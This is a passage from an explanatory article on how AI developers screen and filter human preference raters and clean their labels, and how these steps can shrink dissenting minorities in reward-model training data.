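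Adding gold questions makes it more certain who earns the bonus, but more slowly than it would if raters always worked equally hard. A rater who is nearly sure of the bonus can relax a little and still expect to get it, so effort tends to settle near the pass mark, where luck matters most. The paper proves that if the company wants to keep effort at a chosen level, the variance in who earns the bonus falls roughly in proportion to 1/√(*n* log *n*), where *n* is the number of gold questions. It also proves that in some cases no bonus scheme can do better. At that rate, going from 10 questions to 100 reduces the variance by a factor of about 4.5. The researchers still recommend using between a few tens and a hundred, partly because raters can learn to recognize a small set.

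They draw two criteria for gold questions from this work. The answers should be highly certain, because a rater's choice on an evenly split question doesn't show whether the rater made an effort. The questions should also look like ordinary items, or raters will save their effort for the test. These criteria are hard to meet together, since most ordinary comparisons are close and a pair with an obvious answer may stand out.

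The researchers use a reward model to find suitable pairs. They estimate the probability that people prefer one reply to another from the difference between the model's scores for the two, and the pairs with probabilities closest to 0 or 1 become gold questions. In most of the six preference datasets, the model matched the recorded choice on more than 90 percent of the tenth of pairs it was most certain about. The researchers suggest that human experts then check the selection.

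In their Prolific experiment, half of the ninety raters received two gold questions chosen in this way. The other half received the same two questions with an added sentence telling them which reply to select. In one question, a user wanted to make an ex feel bad on social media. One reply advised against it and the other explained how. The researchers compared the two groups' accuracy on the seven ordinary items.

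| Type of gold question | Accuracy of raters who passed | Accuracy of raters who failed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks like an ordinary item | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Tells the rater what to select | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The researchers conclude that the disguised questions are better at identifying good raters, but the evidence is weak. One answer out of seven is worth 14 points, so the difference between the two gaps is less than a third of an answer per person. With only 45 people in each half, that difference could easily be due to chance. The researchers also offered everyone the same bonus, so the experiment can't show whether it made anyone work harder.

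It also can't show what happens to dissenters. "Accuracy" meant matching the labels already in the dataset, and the researchers used only ordinary items on which a reward model gave those labels more than 90 percent confidence. The instructions also asked which reply was safer, so a rater who finds the reply about the ex preachy can still see that it is the safer one.

### Does certainty protect dissenters?

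If a tenth of all raters would choose the religious condolence, a reward model that estimates this correctly will be only 90 percent certain of the secular one. The gold questions in the experiment had estimated probabilities above 99.99 percent, so no sizable minority should disagree with the key.

But the model can only learn about people whose choices are in its training data. If earlier tests removed most of the religious raters, or the dataset contains only the majority's verdict, the model may be nearly certain of an answer that many people would reject. The requester would then use that answer to test the next group of raters, which helps preserve the majority view.

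An average can also hide a minority even when the data are complete. If 97 percent of raters accept an answer, the rate could be 100 percent in the larger group but only 85 percent in a group that makes up a fifth of the pool. It's also possible that the same 3 percent of raters reject the accepted answer to every gold question, and so all fail the test. The paper's statistical model does not allow for this, because it assumes that a fully committed rater picks each reply with the same probability as the population. If 30 percent of people prefer religious condolences, such a rater would choose them 30 percent of the time, whereas a real religious rater might choose them every time.

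A requester who wants to protect dissenters should therefore check that each relevant group accepts the answer key, instead of relying on the overall figure. The requester must know which groups matter and find enough of their members to ask. When that is impractical, questions about relevance, obvious errors or explicit instructions are safer than questions about tone, values or taste.

### How OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta chose their raters

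OpenAI wanted raters for InstructGPT who were sensitive to the preferences of different groups, but tested them partly on how well they agreed with its own researchers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) lists four criteria. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked replies, and the soft cutoff for each was 75 percent agreement with the researchers. They also wrote replies to delicate prompts and said which cultural groups they could recognize sensitive speech for. OpenAI asked about cultural groups because it couldn't legally hire people by demographic group.

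OpenAI's screening didn't make its raters agree more. The screened raters agreed with one another 72.6 percent of the time, compared with 77.3 percent for raters hired from the same suppliers without screening. Both groups preferred InstructGPT's replies to those of older models, so there is little sign that the screening changed the raters' overall preferences. These averages can't rule out that it removed a small group with different views.

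Anthropic took another approach for the data described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). It invited American raters with Amazon's Masters qualification to chat with its models and choose the better replies. Its researchers then looked at the roughly twenty most active raters, who had supplied about 80 percent of the data, and kept those who wrote sophisticated and varied conversations. The researchers guessed that good writers would also be good judges, and hoped that diverse opinions would make up for less checking. In a later comparison, their own choices matched the raters' only about 63 percent of the time.

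Many of Anthropic's raters would probably have failed a 75 percent cutoff like OpenAI's, though the two companies used different prompts and replies. Anthropic's method didn't penalize anyone for an unusual preference. It may still have favored educated people, and a dataset that depends so heavily on twenty raters can't represent many points of view. Without an answer key, raters also often chose replies with broken web links, an error that a few gold questions could have taught them to look for.

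Meta's tests for *Llama 2* (2023) went furthest. One required candidates to agree with the company's criteria on 80 percent of the answers, including on sensitive topics. Another had 31 questions about grading and ranking replies, and candidates had to match the Meta team's answers on more than 26. Someone with a 95 percent chance of matching the team on each question would pass about 98 percent of the time, while someone with a 75 percent chance would pass about 8 percent of the time. As with InstructGPT, such a test suits a company that wants raters to apply its standards, but not one that wants a sample of public taste.

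### What companies disclose now

These papers describe work from 2022 and 2023, and companies have published much less since. Chalkidis (2025), in *Decoding Alignment*, searched the public documentation of six families of models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba, up to GPT-5 and Claude 4. Most of the information about raters came from the early papers. Chalkidis found nothing further about how OpenAI selects raters for GPT-4 and its successors. According to Anthropic's documents for Claude 3 and Claude 4, outside platforms engage and manage its data workers, whose tasks include choosing the better output. Google wrote that it considers diversity of age, gender and ethnicity for "certain" projects, but didn't describe any screening. The documentation for Alibaba's Qwen models didn't cover the subject.

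Even the detailed accounts don't always make clear who was tested. Chalkidis thinks Meta's four tests may have applied only to people who wrote example replies for Llama 2, not to those who compared replies. But Meta's description refers to "different data collection tasks", which could include both.

The survey dates from September 2025, and companies may have disclosed more since then. Most of what is public about OpenAI's current projects comes from the internal documents that Cox described. Companies have good reason to keep gold questions secret, because publishing them would help people cheat. They could still publish the pass mark, the share of candidates who fail and how they chose the answer key without revealing any questions.

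## Removing raters who disagree with the rest

A requester who has no answer key can give every rater an agreement score and drop the lowest scorers. When the task asks for opinions, a careful rater with unusual views may score lower than someone who never read the items. How often this happens depends on how the requester calculates the score and how careless raters answer.

*Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, 2024) reviews 591 papers that introduced text datasets to see how researchers manage data quality. Of the about 300 that used human raters, 52 percent calculated agreement, 13 percent removed raters who repeatedly did poor work, and 9 percent discarded items because raters disagreed about them. The true figures may be higher, because about half of the papers reported nothing about how they selected or trained their raters.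 The survey covers only papers from leading conferences, so companies may do things differently.

### Scoring one rater against another

Suppose that Ana and Ben each read 100 chatbot replies and decide which ones are harmful.

| | Ben: harmful | Ben: harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana: harmful | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Ana: harmless | 5 | 75 | 80 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

They gave the same answer for 90 replies, so their percent agreement is 90. Much of this could be luck, though. If each of them had marked 20 replies at random, both would have answered "harmless" 64 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.8) and "harmful" 4 percent of the time (0.2 × 0.2), which adds up to 68 percent. Cohen's kappa, which dates from 1960, corrects for this. It divides the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible:

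κ = (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.69.

A requester can average each rater's kappa with all the other raters and use the result as an agreement score.

Suppose most raters share Ana's idea of what is harmful, and four more people rate the same replies. Carl labels every reply harmless without reading it. Finn clicks at random. Dina has a stricter standard than Ana, and marks as harmful the 20 replies Ana marked plus another 25. Emil objects to different things, such as jokes about religion, and marks 20 replies as harmful, only two of which Ana also marked.

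| Rater | Replies marked harmful | Percent agreement with Ana | Kappa with Ana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben (shares Ana's view, makes some mistakes) | 20 | 90 | 0.69 |
| Carl (always "harmless") | 0 | 80 | 0 |
| Dina (stricter) | 45 | 75 | 0.47 |
| Emil (objects to different things) | 20 | 64 | −0.13 |
| Finn (random) | about 50 | about 50 | about 0 |

A requester who removes every rater below 78 percent agreement will lose Dina and Emil but keep Carl. Carl does well because most replies are harmless by Ana's standard, so giving the most common answer matches hers 80 percent of the time. Dina's and Emil's scores drop every time they notice something Ana doesn't mind.

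Using kappa helps Dina. Anyone who always gives the same answer has a kappa of 0 with Ana, because they agree with her exactly as often as chance predicts. But it doesn't help Emil, whose kappa is below zero. A requester who removes only the lowest scorer will remove Emil and keep both people who didn't read the replies.

Krippendorff's alpha is a related measure that works for any number of raters. It divides the raters' disagreement by the disagreement that chance would produce, and subtracts the result from 1. It allows for missing answers and can count two answers that are close on a scale as a smaller disagreement than two that are far apart. Krippendorff considered values of at least 0.8 reliable and values below 0.667 unreliable. Klie and colleagues call such thresholds arbitrary, and most of the alphas they found in published datasets were below 0.667. A requester also can't tell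 from a low alpha which rater to remove, if any.

### Models that estimate the truth and the raters together

Simple agreement scores compare good raters with bad raters as well as with other good ones. In 1979, the statisticians Dawid and Skene proposed a way around this, which Paun, Carpenter and colleagues explain in *Comparing Bayesian Models of Annotation*. Dawid and Skene's model assigns each item one true label, and each rater a table of probabilities showing how often that person gives each answer for each true label.

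Nobody knows the labels or the probabilities at the start, so software alternates between estimating each. It can begin by treating the majority's answers as the true labels and working out each rater's table from them. It then uses the tables to weight each rater's answers and update the labels, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

If the labels settle on Ana's view, Carl's answers stop counting, because he says "harmless" whatever the true label is. Emil marks 10 percent of the supposedly harmful replies as harmful, but 22.5 percent of the supposedly harmless ones. When he marks a reply as harmful, the software therefore counts this as evidence that the reply is harmless and cuts the odds that it is harmful by more than half, so his disagreement strengthens the majority's label.

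Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Whom to Trust with MACE*, were concerned about raters who choose bad labels to maximize their pay. MACE stands for Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation. In this model, each rater has a competence θ, the probability that they are trying on any given item. A rater who is trying always gives the true label. One who isn't trying picks an answer out of habit, such as always "harmless" or anything at random. The probability that a rater gives the answer *a* is therefore

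θ × (1 if *a* is the true label, otherwise 0) + (1 − θ) × *h*(*a*),

where *h*(*a*) is how often the rater picks *a* when not trying. Software estimates the true labels, the competences and the habits together from the answers.

The formula can't represent honest dissent, because in it a rater who is trying always gives the true answer. If Ana's labels are the truth, the competence that best fits Dina's answers is 0.69, so the model treats her as not trying on almost a third of the replies, although she read every one and applied the same standard throughout. Ben, who made ten mistakes, also gets 0.69. Emil gets 0, the same as Carl and Finn.

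When a question does have a right answer, these models are very useful. Paun and colleagues tested them on data from an online game in which players label what the phrases in a text refer to. Seven players had admitted to spamming, which means submitting answers without doing the task. They almost always labeled a phrase as the first mention of something, which is correct for more than 60 percent of phrases in a typical collection. The best spammers were right about 74 percent of the time and the weakest of 19 trusted players about 59 percent, so accuracy alone could not reliably separate the two groups. But MACE gave a typical spammer a competence of 0 and a typical trusted player 0.92.

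Few dataset builders report using such models. Klie and colleagues found two papers that used Dawid and Skene's model and one that used MACE, but only for filtering out spammers.

### A score that allows for ambiguous items

CrowdTruth, another set of methods, is based on the view that not every item has one right answer, so disagreement may mean that the item is ambiguous. *CrowdTruth 2.0* (2018) describes metrics that score raters and items together, so that an ambiguous item doesn't lower careful raters' scores and careless raters don't make a clear item look ambiguous.

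A rater's score is the product of two numbers. The first measures how closely the rater's answers match those of each other rater, with more weight on matches with high-scoring raters. The second measures how closely the rater's answers match everyone else's combined answers. Both give more weight to clear items. The scores depend on one another, so the software recalculates them until they stabilize.

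Penalizing disagreement less on ambiguous items protects raters when opinion is evenly divided, but the smaller a minority is, the more its members are penalized. If ten raters split five to five, only 44 percent of the possible pairs of raters agree, so the item looks ambiguous and the penalty for disagreeing is small. If they split nine to one, 80 percent of the pairs agree, so the item looks clear and the single dissenter is penalized much more.

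Dumitrache, Inel and colleagues (2018), in *Empirical Methodology for Crowdsourcing Ground Truth*, used an earlier version of these scores to remove spammers. They wanted to find people "in constant disagreement", not to penalize disagreement with the majority. Their main rule marked a rater as a spammer if their agreement scores fell outside the standard deviation for the task. They checked a sample of the results by hand.

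Removing raters whose agreement scores are more than one standard deviation below the average can exclude many people even from a good pool. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 16 percent of raters will fall below that cutoff, even if all of them are careful. A rater may also constantly disagree with the others for honest reasons, like a religious rater among secular ones on a project about grief.

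### A test on raters already marked as spammers

In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) tested how well three of these methods tell spammers from other raters. They needed datasets that still contained the spammers' answers and identified the spammers. They considered 22 and could use only two, mostly because this information had never been recorded for the others or had been lost. The datasets without it included MultiPref and HelpSteer2, the two preference datasets in which Zhang, Wang and colleagues counted opposed choices.

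One of the two usable datasets was DICES-350, in which raters judged 350 items for an AI safety project. The other was the survey of Mechanical Turk raters about their work, in which they called the Masters qualification biased. In both, every participant answered every question, and earlier researchers had marked some participants as spammers.

| | DICES-350 | Mechanical Turk survey |
|---|---|---|
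| Raters | 123 | 207 |
| Marked as spammers | 19 (15%) | 40 (19%) |
| Items | 350 | 16 |
| Answer scale | 3 points | 7 points |
| Raters classified correctly if nobody is removed | 85% | 81% |
| Share of raters removed when accuracy peaked | 2–4% | 0% |

Fleisig and colleagues ranked the raters by MACE competence, by CrowdTruth score, by average kappa with the other raters and, for comparison, at random. They removed more and more raters from the bottom of each ranking and checked how many raters each method classified correctly as spammers or genuine. They also measured how much variety remained in the answers and how far each item's average rating had moved from the average among genuine raters.

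Removing a spammer raises the classification accuracy, and removing a genuine rater lowers it. On DICES-350, accuracy with MACE and kappa was highest when only the bottom 2 to 4 percent were removed, which is at most five people. That left at least 14 of the 19 spammers in the pool, but going further removed at least as many genuine raters as spammers. Removing raters with CrowdTruth soon gave lower accuracy than removing nobody. On the Mechanical Turk survey, no method gave higher accuracy than removing nobody, however many people it removed.

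All three filters also made the remaining answers to each item less varied, which random removal did not, and CrowdTruth reduced the variety fastest. In the Mechanical Turk survey, the average ratings hardly changed while the filters removed less than 5 percent of raters, but beyond that they moved further from the genuine raters' averages. CrowdTruth again did the most damage on DICES-350. So the selection effect can appear in a dataset even when the requester only wants to remove careless raters.

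### Why the commonest answer is such a good disguise

These filters work best against people like Finn, who click at random. When Fleisig and colleagues replaced the real spammers with artificial ones who answered at random, all three methods worked well, and their accuracy peaked once they had removed as many people as there were spammers.

Most of the real spammers, however, were hard to distinguish from genuine raters. The recognizable ones behaved more like Carl. The researchers measured the entropy of each person's answers, which is higher the more evenly a rater uses the available options. On a three-point scale, a rater who uses all three answers equally often has an entropy of 1.58 bits, and one who always gives the same answer has an entropy of 0. The spammers who stood out had unusually low entropy, so their answers were less random than those of genuine raters.

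The researchers then created artificial spammers who always gave the most common answer in the dataset. Filtering raters with CrowdTruth or kappa did worse than removing nobody. MACE caught all the spammers on DICES-350, because it can detect raters who always give the same answer. It failed on the Mechanical Turk survey, where one answer was the most common for most questions. A spammer who always gave that answer matched MACE's estimate of the truth every time, and so appeared more competent than raters who gave their own opinions.

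Kappa's failure here is puzzling, since a person who always gives the same answer should get a low score of 0. It may have failed because the artificial spammers all gave the same answer throughout, and kappa is undefined for two people who do that (the formula divides zero by zero). The paper doesn't explain how its software handled these pairs. Kappa did better against the real spammers on DICES-350, so the artificial test doesn't show that it never catches fixed answers.

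In a preference dataset, a rater using the equivalent of Carl's strategy would always choose the longer or better formatted reply. As with the two condolences, this shortcut can match other raters' choices more often than an honest reading does.

The study covers only two datasets, and neither involved choosing between chatbot replies. Earlier researchers labelled the spammers, reportedly using manual checks, attention checks and other signs, and they may have mislabelled some people. If they treated fixed answers as a sign of spam, that could partly explain why the recognizable spammers gave fixed answers. The study also can't establish that the genuine raters whom the filters removed were thoughtful dissenters, since some may have been tired or confused. Its strongest finding is that the methods soon began to remove people whom researchers with more information had decided to keep.

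### How many people the majority leaves out

*On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz, 2021) calculated the kappa between each rater and the majority's labels in three datasets about emotions, sentiment and hate speech. For disgust, 27 of 82 raters had a kappa below 0.3. For whether a text was positive or negative, agreement was similarly low for more than 450 of 1,481 raters. A strict filter that removed everyone below 0.3 would exclude about a third of the raters in each case.

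Some of these people may have misunderstood the task or answered carelessly rather than dissented, as the researchers acknowledge. Kappa can also be low for a rare answer even when two people nearly always agree, and disgust may have been rare. But each rater's own answers counted toward the majority label, which inflated their measured agreement with it.

The researchers also compared groups of raters in the sentiment dataset. White raters had an average kappa of 0.42 with the majority and Black raters had an average of 0.37, a statistically significant difference. There were no significant differences by gender or political affiliation. Kappa varied far more within each racial group than between the two, so a filter would remove many people from both, though probably a somewhat larger share of the Black raters.

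### A separate truth for each group

MACE treats a dissenter as incompetent because it allows only one true label per item. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) proposes a similar model that allows one for each group of raters. A rater who is trying gives their own group's true label, and a rater who isn't trying answers out of habit. If the requester knows that Emil and several others are religious, and they all object to the same jokes, the model can infer that their group considers these replies harmful, and it would then estimate Emil's competence as high.

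Ivey and colleagues first tested this on simulated data, where they knew each rater's real opinions and competence. They created 150 raters, 80 percent in a majority group and 20 percent in a minority, and 500 items with two possible labels. Each item received five ratings. The researchers varied the share of items on which the groups held opposite views, from none to all. Each rater also had some chance of answering at random instead of giving their group's view, and the researchers raised the average chance from 0 to 25 percent.

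NUTMEG recovered the views of both groups in most cases. Majority voting, MACE and three other models became worse at recovering the minority's view as the groups diverged, because a single label can't represent two opposite opinions. NUTMEG's estimates of raters' competence had an average correlation of 0.81 with real competence, compared with 0.58 for MACE. MACE's estimates were about equally poor for both groups, so a requester who relied on them could have misjudged members of the majority as well.

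These figures probably overstate how well NUTMEG works. The simulation followed the model's own assumptions, including that all members of a group share the same opinion, which real groups rarely do. The average also includes extreme cases in which the groups disagreed about everything. The simulated spammers answered at random, while the recognizable spammers in DICES-350 tended to give fixed answers.

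Recovering a small minority's view also takes many ratings per item. When a minority made up 30 percent of the raters, five ratings per item were enough for NUTMEG to recover its view 92 percent of the time. A minority of 10 percent would have needed more than 15. If five raters were chosen at random for each item, 59 percent of items (0.9⁵) would have no ratings from such a minority. A requester could save money by recruiting more people from small groups instead of buying more ratings from everyone.

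The researchers tested the method on real ratings of how polite or offensive texts were, from raters whose gender, age, race and education were known. They trained language models on labels produced in different ways and compared the models' predictions with the answers of new raters from each group. For politeness, models trained on NUTMEG's labels came closest to the groups' answers. For offensiveness, the choice of method made no significant difference, and the researchers suspect that people disagreed for reasons unrelated to the groups. For instance, swearing in a friendly remark offended some people but not others.

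NUTMEG needs to know which group each rater belongs to, so the requester may have to collect and protect personal information. The requester must also choose a grouping that is relevant to the disagreement. If the disagreement is about religion and the data include only age and gender, Emil will look incompetent again. Anyone who disagrees with their own group will also look incompetent. In the politeness and offensiveness tests, the researchers left out groups that had supplied 5 percent of the ratings or less, so the smallest minorities did not benefit.

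Ivey and colleagues suggest that requesters without such information could group raters by their answers, although they didn't test this. Such grouping could protect dissenters whose views don't follow demographic lines. It could also put everyone who always answers "harmless" into one group, and the software would then treat their habit as a shared opinion.

### Asking raters to judge their own reasons

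A requester can also find out whether a rater has a reason for an unusual answer. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) had four people decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and explain every label they gave. For example, if a man is playing a guitar in the street, one person may say it follows that a musician is performing, while another may point out that he could be tuning the guitar.

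The four raters later judged whether each label and explanation, including their own, made sense. According to *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), which reuses the data, they did this two months later, without knowing who had written what. They had written 1,933 explanations for the 500 items, and each rater judged all of them, for a total of 7,732 judgments.

As Fleisig and colleagues summarize the method, a label counts as an error if the rater who gave it doesn't accept their own reasoning in the second round. The other three raters don't have to agree with the label. A rater who alone thinks the man isn't performing, but still finds their own argument convincing two months later, honestly disagrees with the others. If they reject the argument on rereading it, they probably made a mistake.

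This would protect both Dina and Emil, but it is slow and expensive. Weber-Genzel and colleagues tested whether software could find the errors instead. GPT-4 did best but was still worse than people. The method would also be less reliable for preferences than for logic, because raters often change their minds about close calls without having made a mistake. A careless rater could also have a chatbot write the explanations, but might then struggle to recognize which ones to defend.

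If Emil's agreement score is low, the requester could ask him to explain ten of his answers, then show him those explanations a few weeks later, mixed in with other people's. This would cost far less than collecting explanations for the whole dataset, and would give him a chance to keep his place.

### How to remove fewer of the wrong people

Anyone who filters raters by agreement alone should remove very few. Fleisig and colleagues found that removing less than 5 percent of raters did the least damage, and on one of their datasets, removing nobody worked at least as well as any filter. This leaves most spammers in the pool, so the requester needs other evidence to find them, such as impossibly fast answers or failed gold questions.

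Fixed patterns are worth looking for, and they are easy to find in preference datasets. If the requester randomizes which reply appears on the left, a careful rater will choose the left one about half the time, whatever their taste. Someone who always prefers the religious condolence, for example, will find it on the left about as often as on the right. The chance that a careful rater picks the same side 20 times in a row is less than one in 500,000, so a requester can remove raters who do this without penalizing anyone's opinions.

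Other patterns are harder to judge. A rater who always picks the longer reply may simply like detail, and one who marks nothing as harmful may be hard to offend. The requester can add a few long replies that are plainly off topic, or threats that nobody could call harmless, to the task and see whether the pattern continues. Removing the reward for shortcuts also helps. Dumitrache and colleagues required raters who answered that no label applied to explain why, because that answer would otherwise have been the quickest.

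Low agreement is also a poor reason to withhold payment. Klie and colleagues recommend paying removed raters for completed work unless there is compelling evidence of serious fraud. The requester should also keep the removed answers so that others can check later whether the filter removed spammers or dissenters. Fleisig and colleagues had only two datasets to work with because the removed answers were missing from others.

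Requesters should report their results with and without the people they removed. Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026), researchers at the AI company Cohere, did this in *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, a study of how to score search results. They compared a new scoring method with the usual one by checking which matched human raters' verdicts. When only one method matched, it was the new one 72.4 percent of the time. A separate team managed the raters and could exclude people for reasons such as failed attention checks or low agreement with others, but not for favoring either method. It excluded one person, and restoring that person's 14 reviews changed the figure to 72.3 percent.

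The result could hardly have changed much, because the other 46 raters had supplied 933 reviews. If a project removes 15 percent of its raters, the two figures could be far apart, and readers would need both to see how much the conclusion depends on which raters were kept.

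## Merging ratings and training a reward model on them

Dissenting answers that pass every check on raters can still be lost when a developer prepares the ratings for training. If four people rate a pair of replies and disagree, the developer has to merge their answers into one label, drop the pair, or train on each answer separately.

Most developers merge ratings by majority vote, which Zhang, Wang and colleagues call standard practice. They merged the four ratings of each MultiPref pair this way for some of their reward models. Through this aggregation effect, the model gets the same label for a three-to-one split as for a unanimous vote.

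### How NVIDIA keeps the ratings that agree

The chip company NVIDIA discards the ratings that agree least with the others, then averages the rest. For its HelpSteer2 dataset, raters scored each reply's helpfulness on a five-point scale. As Wang, Dong and colleagues explain in *HelpSteer2* (2024), three people scored each reply, and two more did so if the scores were more than two points apart. NVIDIA then kept only the three scores that agreed most. Scale AI, the contractor that supplied about 1,000 raters, also removed ratings by people who consistently disagreed with others. The final dataset left out about half of all ratings.

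NVIDIA used a similar rule when raters compared the two replies directly. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), three to five people rated most pairs from −3 (the first reply is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no option for a tie. NVIDIA kept the three most similar ratings, averaged them and rounded the result.

Suppose five people rate the condolences. Three say the secular reply is better (−2) and two say the religious reply is better (2). The three most similar ratings are all −2, so the dataset records a clear preference for the secular reply, as if the raters had been unanimous.

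This filtering raised the kappa for the direct comparisons from 0.489 to 0.843, which the paper presents as evidence that removing outliers improves agreement. But such a filter would raise agreement even if people chose at random. If five people each toss a coin to choose between two replies, at least three will choose the same one, and keeping only those three choices produces perfect agreement. A high kappa after filtering is thus very little evidence of how carefully anyone worked. Some of the earlier improvement in HelpSteer2 was probably more meaningful, because NVIDIA had also clarified its guidelines, for example on how to judge a reply when the instructions were unclear.

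### Dropping contested pairs, or never collecting the dissent

NVIDIA dropped a pair if even its three closest ratings were more than two points apart, which removed 10 percent of the direct comparisons. It then dropped 22 percent of the remaining pairs because their average rating rounded to zero, as happens when two raters slightly prefer one reply and a third slightly prefers the other. Together, the two rules removed about 30 percent of the pairs.

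NVIDIA still used these rules for a much larger dataset, with over 40,000 pairs and more than 6,400 raters. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) explain in *HelpSteer3-Preference* that a large disagreement suggests the task was "overly subjective" or that raters missed something important. The dataset includes the pairs that average to zero, but NVIDIA didn't train its reward models on them.

Dropping a contested pair at least avoids presenting disagreement as agreement. But users will still ask contested questions, and the reward model will have to score the replies. If its training data contains no divided pairs about grief, for example, it will score replies to contested questions about grief using whatever it learned from pairs where raters agreed.

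A platform could also avoid paying for dissent. *Minority Reports* (Liao, Klugmann and colleagues, 2025) describes software that predicts whether a planned rating will differ from the eventual majority, and cancels it if so. In simulations with two sets of images, the software cancelled over 35 percent of repeated ratings and preserved more than 99.9 percent of the majority's labels. This makes sense when the question is whether a picture shows a pedestrian. But on a project about condolences, such software could identify which raters usually prefer the religious reply and cancel their ratings.

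### Flipping labels

A developer who thinks a label is wrong can also swap the chosen and rejected replies. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) did this in *Skywork-Reward-V2* with a collection of 40 million pairs, mostly from public datasets whose replies came from AI models. Fewer than twenty people checked a small part of the collection, using search engines and AI tools, and the researchers trained what they called a gold reward model on the results.

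They then used the gold model to sort the rest. They kept a pair if both the gold model and either a second reward model or a group of AI judges agreed with its original label. They ended up keeping 26 million pairs and discarding 14 million, and tried to recover some of the discarded pairs by flipping their labels. They trained their main models only on the kept pairs. An experimental version also trained on flipped pairs did better, averaging 88.6 on seven benchmarks, compared with 85.8.

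The researchers tested the sorting by having people judge a random sample of pairs. The judges agreed with the label on 86 percent of the kept pairs and with the new label on 92 percent of the flipped ones. When the researchers sorted the pairs with two older reward models instead, the figures were 71 and 60 percent.

This is good evidence that most of the flips corrected mistakes. Few of them can have overruled a human dissenter, because the researchers had put all pairs with human labels into the earlier stage, where people did some of the checking. But agreement on matters of taste could be much lower than the 86 percent average. The researchers estimated that about three quarters of the pairs were objective. If people accepted 95 percent of the kept labels on those, they accepted only 59 percent on the rest.

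The gold model was also trained on labels from people who followed written guidelines for each pair instead of giving their own preferences, and who discarded pairs they couldn't decide on. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this "may not fully capture minority preferences".

### The case for cleaning

Cleaned data seem to produce better reward models, at least on the usual tests. A model trained on HelpSteer2's roughly 10,000 pairs of replies got 88.8 percent of the comparisons right in RewardBench, a common benchmark, while the same model trained on Anthropic's much larger 2022 dataset got 73.9 percent. HelpSteer2 also contained replies from stronger models, so the filtering may explain only part of the difference.

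Yeh and Li (2025) made the broadest comparison in *Clean First, Align Later*, testing 13 cleaning methods on four preference datasets. In the most consistently successful method, six public reward models scored both replies in each pair, and the researchers removed the pair if more than half of the models contradicted its label. In a variant, they flipped the label instead. They then trained a chatbot on each version of the data using direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from the pairs without a separate reward model. The table gives the average score that another reward model assigned to the chatbot's replies.

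| Dataset | No cleaning | Disputed pairs removed | Disputed labels flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-HH | 6.00 | 7.29 | 7.01 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 4.25 | 4.03 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 8.48 | 3.18 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.83 | 5.46 |

Removing pairs helped on all four datasets, while flipping labels made the chatbot worse on three. Yeh and Li read fifty of the disputed HelpSteer2 pairs to find out why. Many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions with no information about the products. Neither reply to such a prompt is likely to be good, so swapping the labels doesn't help. Some of the disputed labels were already correct.

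Flipping probably worked for Skywork because of the human checking. When Liu and colleagues repeated their early rounds without human guidance, flipping made almost no difference, and the resulting reward models scored about 74 instead of 83.

Liu and colleagues also give a reason not to mix opposite preferences. In early experiments, which they describe as under-studied, reward models trained on such mixtures tended to learn irrelevant cues such as text formatting. If religious and secular raters' preferences about the content of a condolence cancel out, its layout may be the only pattern left for the model to learn. Keeping all the dissenting ratings could then produce a model that serves nobody well.

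But these tests can't show how cleaning affects minorities. Liu and colleagues noticed that the pairs in several benchmarks had strong preference signals, and a model trained only on clear cases should do well on those. Yeh and Li used a reward model and GPT-4o to evaluate their chatbots. A human check supported GPT-4o's judgments, but it covered only fifty examples from one dataset. A chatbot could improve on all these measures while getting worse for religious users.

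Yeh and Li define cleaning as removing unreliable data, including labels that favor a reply when the other is "genuinely preferable". They acknowledge that no ground truth exists for preference data, so they can't count how many good labels a method removes. If four of the six reward models score secular condolences above religious ones, Yeh and Li's method will keep all the labels that favor the secular reply and delete the others.

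### How a 20 percent minority shrinks

Suppose that 20 percent of raters honestly prefer the religious condolence, B, and the rest prefer the secular one, A. If the developer trains on every rating separately, B gets 20 percent of the labels. If three randomly chosen raters vote, B wins only when at least two of them prefer it. The chance of that is

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 10.4 percent.

If an entry test has already cut the dissenters to 11.7 percent of the pool, as in the earlier example with ten gold questions, B wins only 3.8 percent of the majority votes. Larger panels also worsen the problem. Even without an entry test, B wins 5.8 percent of the time with five raters, compared with 10.4 percent with three.

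Most reward models turn these shares into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each reply a score *r* and assumes that a rater chooses A over B with probability

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B)).

Only the gap between the scores matters. If it is 0, raters should be equally likely to choose either reply. If A is ahead by 1, they should choose it 73 percent of the time, and if it is ahead by 3, about 95 percent of the time.

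Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If A has won a share *s* of the labels for a pair, and the model predicts that A wins with probability *p*, the quantity to maximize is

*s* ln *p* + (1 − *s*) ln(1 − *p*).

This is largest when *p* equals *s*, so the best-fitting gap is ln(*s*/(1 − *s*)). If 80 percent of the labels are for A, the gap is ln 4, or about 1.39. The last row of the table also includes a reporting effect.

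| What happens before training | Labels for B | Score gap in favor of A |
|---|---|---|
| Every rating counts separately | 20% | 1.39 |
| Entry test | 11.7% | 2.02 |
| Three-rater vote | 10.4% | 2.15 |
| Entry test, then three-rater vote | 3.8% | 3.23 |
| Entry test, half of the remaining dissenters report A, then three-rater vote | 1.0% | 4.60 |

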